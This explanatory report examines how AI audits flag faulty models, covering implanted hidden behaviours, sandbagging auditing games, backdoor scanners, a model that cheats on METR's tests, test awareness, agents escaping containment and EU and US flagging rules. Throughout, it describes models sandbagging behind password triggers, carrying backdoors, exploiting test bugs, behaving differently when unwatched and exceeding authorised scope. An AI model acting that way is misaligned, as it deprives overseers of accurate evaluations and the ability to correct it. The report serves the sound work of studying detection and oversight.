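### When the answer key is wrong

All of these success rates assume that the implanted models behave as their makers intended. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this for 13 AuditBench models before using them in their experiment. They set two criteria in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the original model, with the lower end of the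 confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 passed. Those that failed included the models for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia.

An auditor that finds nothing in a model that may have no real fault is marked as failing, perhaps wrongly. Suppose a tool finds the fault in 6 of the 7 models that passed and in none of the other 6. Its measured success rate would be 46% (6 of 13), but if the other 6 had no real fault, its true sensitivity would be 86% (6 of 7).

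However, Kane and colleagues' check does not overturn AuditBench's main results. They tested smaller versions built on a different model, Qwen3-14B. In Sheshadri and colleagues' check, all of the Llama versions showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did. A strict 50% criterion also suits blatant behaviours better than subtle ones, and AuditBench's secret loyalty is meant to be subtle. Still, it makes sense to check that test models show their intended behaviours before using them to grade an auditing tool.

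Kane and colleagues tested a new kind of detector that trains a small part of a model, usually 3% to 25% of its adjustable numbers, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour should learn it faster than a model that doesn't. The researchers compared each of the seven AuditBench models that passed the check with ordinary Qwen3-14B, and the method worked on all seven.

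The researchers also built five models, each with a behaviour that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody was checking its answers, and a matching control for each without the behaviour. They first tried ten established methods for getting a model to reveal such a secret, such as writing the beginning of a confession and having the model finish it. The control models "confessed" about as often as the faulty ones, so a confession had a likelihood ratio of about 1. An auditor with only one model to examine could have mistaken it for strong evidence. Training 5% of the model did distinguish each faulty model from its control.

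The detector has two drawbacks for screening many systems. The auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the detector misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

### The auditing games

In 2025, AISI ran an experiment that did include sound models. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work there, split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring below their real ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were sound, but the red team gave them harmless features that might look suspicious. The blue team, three or four people, then had to work out which models sandbagged without knowing how many did.

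In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. At the end of each phase it gave its probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
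| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it flagged all three sound models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models.

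Yew, Maple and Baobab each had a harmless feature that could cause a false alarm. Yew's scores would look too low for its apparent size, Maple's reasoning was hard to follow, and Baobab's double negatives set off the deception probes, which had also reacted to double negatives in other models. The probes still gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

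Training helped more. When the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores jumped, revealing its hidden ability. In later analysis, such training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a jump did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training more confidently for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

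The blue team also ran out of time before trying this training on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak, but they reached this view after learning the answers, when choosing the right method is much easier.

The games don't provide a false positive rate for ordinary use, because the red team was trying to cause false alarms and most developers aren't. In an easier practice game, where the red team made little effort, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though this missed one sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The main game does show that skilled people can spend weeks of working time on five models and still flag the wrong ones.

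### Scanning for backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoor scanners have better published results than most other detectors, and some researchers have also tested them on clean models.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with this kind of backdoor.

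Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is weak evidence that the scanner's false positive rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Suppose that 2% of the models on a public website have a backdoor. Only about 8% of flagged models would have one if the false positive rate were 20%, compared with all of them if the rate were zero. It would take several hundred clean models to show that the rate is below 1%.

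The 88% detection rate may not carry over to other backdoors either. The scanner has the model generate text freely, on the assumption that the model has memorised its trigger and will sometimes repeat it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it, though this tested only one step of the scanner.

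How many false alarms a scanner raises can depend on which of its labels a reviewer acts on. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that another scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". A reviewer who acts only on "backdoored" has no false alarms in this small set, but one who also acts on "suspicious" flags all 22 models. Here, "suspicious" was slight evidence that a model was clean, since every clean model received that label and only one of the five backdoored models did.

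Detectors that read activations have also had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that recognised, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model with a known type of backdoor was about to misbehave. Such scores may not carry over to other faults. Goyal and colleagues found that their lie detectors did less well on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

### Do implanted faults resemble natural ones?

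Researchers implant faults in AI systems so that they can check flags against a known answer, but an implanted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in training.

An implanted fault may be easier to detect than a natural one because the training that implants it is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings, while a natural fault could be spread more widely. A detector that responds to signs of recent narrow training would do well in an experiment but might miss a fault that developed gradually over months.

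Implanted faults may be harder to detect than accidental ones because the people who implant them can hide them deliberately. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it, so the chain of thought contained no evidence of it. A model that had come to underperform for its own reasons might well write them down. Implanted faults are therefore a good stand-in for sabotage by a malicious developer, but a much less certain one for faults that arise by accident.

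Some tests have used natural faults. Other researchers had run a large automated search that found prompts that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a small add-on to the model on examples of each behaviour. For the false claims about code, the model reached 64% of the score it reached when they trained the whole add-on. For the other two behaviours, it reached 0%. Their method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't. These results are encouraging, but they cover two behaviours that the researchers already knew about.

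Faulty models are also presumably much rarer among the systems a reviewer has to screen than in these experiments, where their share was 100% in AuditBench, 40% in AISI's main game and 23% in Tanveer's set. A detector's predictive value would therefore differ in practice even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes testers agree on everything a model did but still disagree on its score. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day.

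GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The result depends on what the scorer does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
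| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a regulator required in-depth review for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours (a hypothetical threshold), Sol would not need review under the first rule, but under the third its time horizon would be more than ten times the threshold.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success can greatly overestimate the model, because finding a hidden answer doesn't require the ability to work it out. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

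METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

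The cheating was a more reliable flag than any of the scores. Sol broke the rules of the test unusually often, whichever scoring rule one prefers, and METR had transcripts showing how. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, much as the instructions affected Astra's behaviour in AISI's tests.

### Test awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which mostly makes clean results less reliable. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 systems are faulty and a test catches 80% of them. A system that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being faulty, down from 2%. If half of the faulty systems recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40% of them, and a system that passes has about a 1.3% chance of being faulty. A reviewer who didn't know this would think the risk had fallen by almost four-fifths, when it had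 fallen by only about a third.

A flag can also be misleading if a model attacks a target only because it thinks it is being tested and nothing is real, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's tests.

OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring. The qualification is important because Astra had looked better than Sol in several of OpenAI's own tests.

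The usual way to measure test awareness is to look for it in the model's chain of thought. OpenAI counts what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought includes reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. The count is useful but incomplete, since a model may take account of a test without writing about it. If the count falls from one model to the next, the newer model may notice tests less often or just mention them less. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

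METR anticipated this problem in its June post on Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and would probably catch something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's better results could therefore mean that OpenAI fixed some of Sol's faults, that Astra shows them less during tests, or both. METR thinks a conventional evaluation before release cannot settle such a question, because answering it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

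This argument goes too far if it counts both good and bad behaviour against a model, because then no test could clear it. Test awareness alone is also weak evidence of a fault, since a sound model may notice a test as easily as a faulty one. The reasonable response is to give the clean result less weight and to look for evidence that test awareness can't distort as easily, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

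### What makes a flag credible

The easiest check is to repeat the test, in case the first result was a fluke. Repeating identical prompts only guards against chance, because a flaw in the prompts will recur every time. A better replication uses new wording, a different scorer and, if possible, a different team.

Researchers who build detectors can also test them on models from repeated training runs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method meant to recover part of a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights. For some backdoors, the researchers trained several models from different random starting points to check whether the method worked in general or had succeeded on one model by chance.

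A flag also needs a comparison model that went through the same test. Kane and colleagues learned from their control models that confessions were worthless as evidence in their experiment. The study of backdoor triggers uses a stricter comparison. Alongside the real trigger, the researchers trained the model on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest behaviour. The method for finding the trigger got no credit for picking a decoy, so it couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a phrase was special.

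AISI's blue team had only a small, weak model as a trusted reference, and the rules prevented it from comparing the five suspects with one another. A real reviewer can often make a better comparison, for example by testing the developer's previous model or a competitor's model of similar ability.

Evaluators should check the test for faults before attributing an anomaly to the model. During AISI's games, many runs of noughts and crosses timed out for two of the models, and in some cases the results differed significantly between more and less powerful computers. Someone who compared those scores without knowing about the timeouts might have mistaken an effect of the hardware for an anomaly in the model. Evaluators should also check the scoring program and the model's instructions and permissions, preferably with the help of someone who did not write them.

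Finally, the auditor should decide what will count as a flag before seeing any results. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests for different faults on a sound model, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Deciding when to stop based on the results causes a similar problem. If an auditor recalculates an ordinary significance test after every new case and stops as soon as the result looks significant, even a sound model will be flagged with enough cases.

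Auditors often change their tests partway through an audit to follow up something odd. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this while limiting the risk of false alarms. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each case that the system will fail. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to make money from a system that meets the required standard. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the auditor concludes that the system falls short. The chance of this happening to a system that meets the standard is at most 5% (1 divided by 20), whatever cases the auditor chooses and whenever the audit stops.

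For example, suppose the standard is 90% correct answers, and the auditor bets that the real figure is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 3 (30% divided by 10%), and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). Three wrong answers in a row turn 1 unit into 27, which is above the 20-unit limit and justifies a flag. Four wrong answers among the first nine cases also justify one, because they leave about 23 units. The auditor can choose each new case based on the previous ones but must fix the standard and the limit at the start.

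Zhou and colleagues treat a pass more cautiously. They point out that a system that passes a targeted search has passed only that search, and that a weak auditor can't certify much by finding nothing.

A fixed rule also helps readers judge a disputed score. METR usually counted cheating as failure, so Sol's 11.3-hour result followed from that practice rather than from picking the most convenient of three results. METR also published the other two, so readers could see how much the rule affected the score.

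## What do current rules require before a system is singled out?

Current rules require little to flag an AI system, and most require more to restrict it. In the EU, a panel of experts can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" a problem with a model. In the US, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached a secret threshold, provided its developer has offered it for testing. Developers also apply their own thresholds.

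| | EU scientific panel | US government | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flags | A majority of the panel's members | The director of the NSA | The company's staff and leadership |
| Evidence | A concrete risk, or signs that the model is among the most capable | Results on a classified hacking benchmark | The company's tests of dangerous abilities |
| Standard | "Reason to suspect" | A secret threshold | A written description of an ability, which the company interprets |
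| Reasons given | A written explanation to the regulator | Results shared "as appropriate" | Whatever the company publishes |
| Developer's chance to reply | No right to reply before the alert, but a right to reply before a fine | None in the order | The developer makes the decision itself |

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts must be independent of AI model providers.

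According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The first ground concerns the model itself, and would apply if test records showed it attacking outside companies, for example. The second concerns the model's class, and would apply if, for example, the panel suspected that a provider had trained a model above the Act's compute threshold without notifying the Commission.

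Neither ground requires the panel to compare the model with its peers. A risk can be concrete and identifiable even if every leading model poses it. The panel could therefore send an alert about only one of the five models that AISI caught cheating in cybersecurity tests.

The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel may add any other information it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. It does not have to ask the provider for an explanation first, or report how often its evidence would produce a false alarm.

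The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 out of 60, to support an alert. The Commission set this threshold because an alert could have serious implications for a provider. But a vote doesn't measure how strongly each expert suspects a problem, so 31 experts who each see a 10% chance of a serious fault could send an alert, even though 30 who are certain of one could not.

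The panel may also struggle to get evidence from inside a company. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to request information from a provider, but only if a third of the panel backs the request. The member must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request is no broader than necessary, and the AI Office can refuse.

If the AI Office agrees, only the lead member and the task's contributors, normally two, can see what the provider sends. Up to 57 of the 60 experts might then vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it makes the vote a weaker check on the three people who have read the evidence.

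The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the AI Office refuses a request for information, it has to give the panel its reasons. The regulation does not explicitly require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

### What can follow an alert

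The AI Office can act without first receiving an alert. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can request any information it needs to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, even if it doesn't suspect a problem with any particular model. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can next evaluate the model if it has too little information to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert on the first ground. A request for access to the model must give reasons as well as a purpose, so the Commission must explain more to the provider as its demands become more intrusive.

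Article 92 does not mention alerts on the second ground. Those can instead lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The provider then has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. This division is sensible because evidence that a model belongs to a class is a better reason to apply that class's rules than to suspect the model of a particular fault.

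Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. By comparison, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The stated aim is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Switching off the logging should also make it harder for the provider to see the test questions and prepare a model for them.

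The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which is a much higher standard than "reason to suspect". In the earlier example, a flagged system had a 25% chance of being faulty. That would be enough for suspicion on any ordinary reading, but probably not for a substantiated concern.

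Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate", and sets no separate standard of evidence for doing so. As written, the article therefore requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for a new safeguard on systemic-risk grounds, but not before it asks for the model to be withdrawn. A court might well expect more evidence for the harsher measure.

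### When the provider can answer

The AI Office can choose whether to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any request for information, access or measures. In this dialogue the provider can explain an odd result, describe its own tests or offer to fix a problem. The Commission can make such an offer binding and end the matter.

A provider has stronger rights when it faces a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider also receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they agree not to share it with the provider.

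If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that looks right on a first examination of the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. The article granting this power sets no minimum time for a reply.

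This is the closest EU equivalent to the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The main difference is that the Commission has to identify an apparent breach of the Act, which gives the provider something specific to dispute or correct. The disadvantage is that a model may be dangerous even if its provider complies with every rule, in which case the Commission would presumably have to rely on Article 93, without the emergency procedure.

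### Complaints and national authorities

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that its provider has broken the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. These companies may notice faults that a general test misses, because they see how a model behaves in one product over months. Some also compete with the provider, so the AI Office has reason to check their evidence.

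National authorities supervise many other AI systems, such as a tool that a hospital buys to sort patients. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That wording sounds slightly stricter than the panel's "reason to suspect", but the evaluation is mandatory once the threshold is met, whereas the AI Office may close an alert without doing anything.

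The developer of such a system has no right to argue its case before the evaluation begins. It gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority orders corrective measures, unless the matter is too urgent. Like the AI Office's procedure, this one gives the developer more protection against penalties than against investigation.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* allows a national authority to ask the AI Office to look into one of these systems only if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect that the provider or deployer has broken the Act. The authority must name the rules in question and describe the facts.

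The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not. It has only two weeks to respond to an alert from the scientific panel. So if a national authority and the panel noticed the same fault in ChatGPT's model on the same day, the Office would usually answer the panel months earlier.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of information requests, one of which covered safety, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

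The two sets were based on different kinds of evidence. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the safety questions went to the largest AI companies. Nobody had to suspect a particular model before asking them. The companies in the second set had each failed to publish something, and anyone could check that they had. Such a failure is system-specific evidence of a breach, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

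On 6 November the Commission sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

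The companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen still lacked complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A regulator that relies on incident reports will therefore miss the developers that monitor their agents least.

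The scientific panel helped write the November questions. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment. None of these accounts mentions a question about how many test runs the companies had carried out. Without that number, the Commission could compare the companies' total breaches but not their breach rates.

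No qualified alert or formal evaluation was publicly known by late November. The panel was still planning its first work on evaluations. Uuk describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. An alert could exist without the public knowing, because the list of what the panel must publish does not mention alerts by name.

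The panel had plausible grounds for one, because agents running on two OpenAI models broke into a real company, which is much more than a vague suspicion. It was less clear whether the risk existed "at Union level", though the answer to the Commission's question about effects in Europe should help to settle that. OpenAI also never meant to release the main model involved, so rules written for models on the EU market may not clearly cover it.

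### The US order on frontier models

The American scheme covers only the danger of hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" only through its score on the classified hacking benchmark. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the final decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. A model that deceived its users, or that could help someone make a biological weapon, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

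Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government up to 30 days of early access. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't approach the government is not flagged. The order also cannot be used to create a licensing system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The first is a particular problem for screening because a developer that expects its model to do badly has the most reason to decline.

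A developer that takes part gets few procedural rights. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but does not require them to explain a designation or hear an objection. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The lack of rights would matter less if designation led only to a 30-day inspection that the developer had agreed to.

However, the government has shown it can do much more. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to suspend Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer may hesitate to show the government a powerful new model if the government might then shut it down.

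### Secret thresholds

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than smaller competitors did.

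There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that had them could train a model to answer them, or to fail them on purpose, making the score unreliable. Questions about real software might also reveal vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, or show other countries what the NSA can do. The threshold may also be worth hiding, because a developer that knew it could keep a model just below it.

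These reasons don't apply to everything the government has withheld. It could explain who reviews a disputed result, how often it retests a model and how many models it has designated without revealing any test questions.

Outsiders also can't tell how often the benchmark is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 60 correct. A model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 60 by luck. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 240, its chance falls to about 2.5%. The reliability of a designation could therefore depend heavily on the number of tasks, which is currently classified.

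The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, so that the benchmark can be checked without being published. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

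This would add time and cost, as the Federation acknowledges. The centres also depend on the government for funding, even if they don't depend on developers, so they might be slow to criticise an important client. Still, specialists with security clearance could find a faulty task or a badly placed threshold, the problems that secrecy worsens most. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, but that would affect who gets early access to a model, not which models the government flags.

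### The White House accord

A second voluntary scheme applies to companies instead of individual models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and set these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
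- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The auditors should therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but until the standards are ready, an auditor has no agreed basis for deciding which model to examine closely. The dates the White House announced do not settle whether an auditor who finds an anomaly must tell the government, or whether the company alone can decide what to do about it.

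The accord's controls concern whether a model goes where it should not, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. In the Hugging Face break-in, a model did go where it should not, though this also took considerable hacking skill.

### Developers' own thresholds

Large developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model develops them. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. Staff first run automated tests, each with a warning score. A model that reaches that score may get a "deep dive", which can include attacks by expert testers or long studies by outside specialists.

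An internal advisory group then recommends whether to treat the ability as "High" or "Critical", and OpenAI's leadership decides. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A Critical one could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High ability calls for safeguards before release, and Critical ability also calls for them during development. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

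Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework sets an alert threshold below each one, so that staff have time to prepare before a model reaches the dangerous level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability, although Google concluded that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Early alerts produce more false positives by design, which is reasonable if the immediate result is only more frequent testing.

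Anthropic used to choose models for comprehensive assessment partly by how much they had changed. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model was assessed if it represented at least four times as much effective compute as the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for better training methods. This rule was easy to check but fairly crude, since a small change in training can alter how a model behaves.

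Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Its response to a flag therefore depends partly on its competitors' progress, which is not evidence of whether the flag was right.

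### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI first applied its highest cyber level, Critical, in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model where the work did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, but gave only a small group access to the model's full hacking abilities.

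The EU's "reason to suspect" standard requires evidence that a model may be dangerous before it is singled out, while OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard singles a model out unless there is evidence that it is not dangerous.

If a company takes precautions unless the risk is shown to be low, a weaker test leads it to restrict more models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has reached the Critical level, and the company takes precautions unless that chance is below 1%. The test never flags a model that is below the level. If it catches 95% of models that have reached the level, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%, and the company can lift the precautions. If it catches only half of them, a pass leaves a chance of about 5%, and the precautions stay. A regulator that waited for a positive result would instead flag fewer models with the weaker test.

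The company's rule is safer for an ability that could cause great harm, and it gives developers a reason to build better tests. But the rule works only if the company is honest about what its tests can miss. A developer that wants to release a model quickly can describe a weak negative result as a strong one, and outsiders rarely have enough information to object.

### The model that OpenAI held back

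On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model, to the public. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, since a model that stops at every obstacle stays within its limits but finishes less work. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

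OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical because of what it could do, and released it with restrictions. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The ability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework alone would not have led to that decision, because a model can exceed its instructions at any level of skill.

Jain's statement did not include a pass mark, a rate of violations or a comparison with GPT-6 Astra on staying within scope, so it is unclear whether the new model behaved worse than the one OpenAI was already selling. If the two behaved about the same, OpenAI had raised its standard, and the older model should be reviewed again too. The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a release that no regulator had asked it to stop.

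The more firmly developers commit to such decisions, the more outsiders can rely on them. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, rated none of the companies it assessed above "weak". Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google DeepMind got 20%. In 2024, SaferAI had criticised Anthropic for replacing precise thresholds with looser descriptions, which are harder for others to check.

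Those ratings are older than Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's decisions about the Astra models, so the scores may be out of date, but the criticism about precision still applies. OpenAI has a written definition of Critical cyber ability, so an outside tester could at least argue about whether Astra meets it. Nobody outside the company can argue about GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way until OpenAI publishes the standard that the model did not meet.

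## When is singling out a system unfair or uninformative?

A developer whose model comes under review may object that the review will be uninformative or that the choice of its model was unfair. Reviewers should consider these objections separately, because a better test can make a review more informative without making the choice of model fairer.

### Two complaints and how to test them

A review is uninformative if no likely result would change what anyone does. Suppose a regulator will restrict a model only if the chance of a serious fault is above 50%, and the chance is now 2%. If a review catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, failing the review raises the chance to about 14% and passing lowers it to about 0.5%. The regulator would leave the model on the market either way. The review is then worth doing only if a failure would lead to a smaller step, such as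 closer monitoring or a better test.

Singling out one system for review is also not very informative if reviewers would find the same behavior in systems that nobody reviewed. For example, AISI found cheating in all five models it tested.

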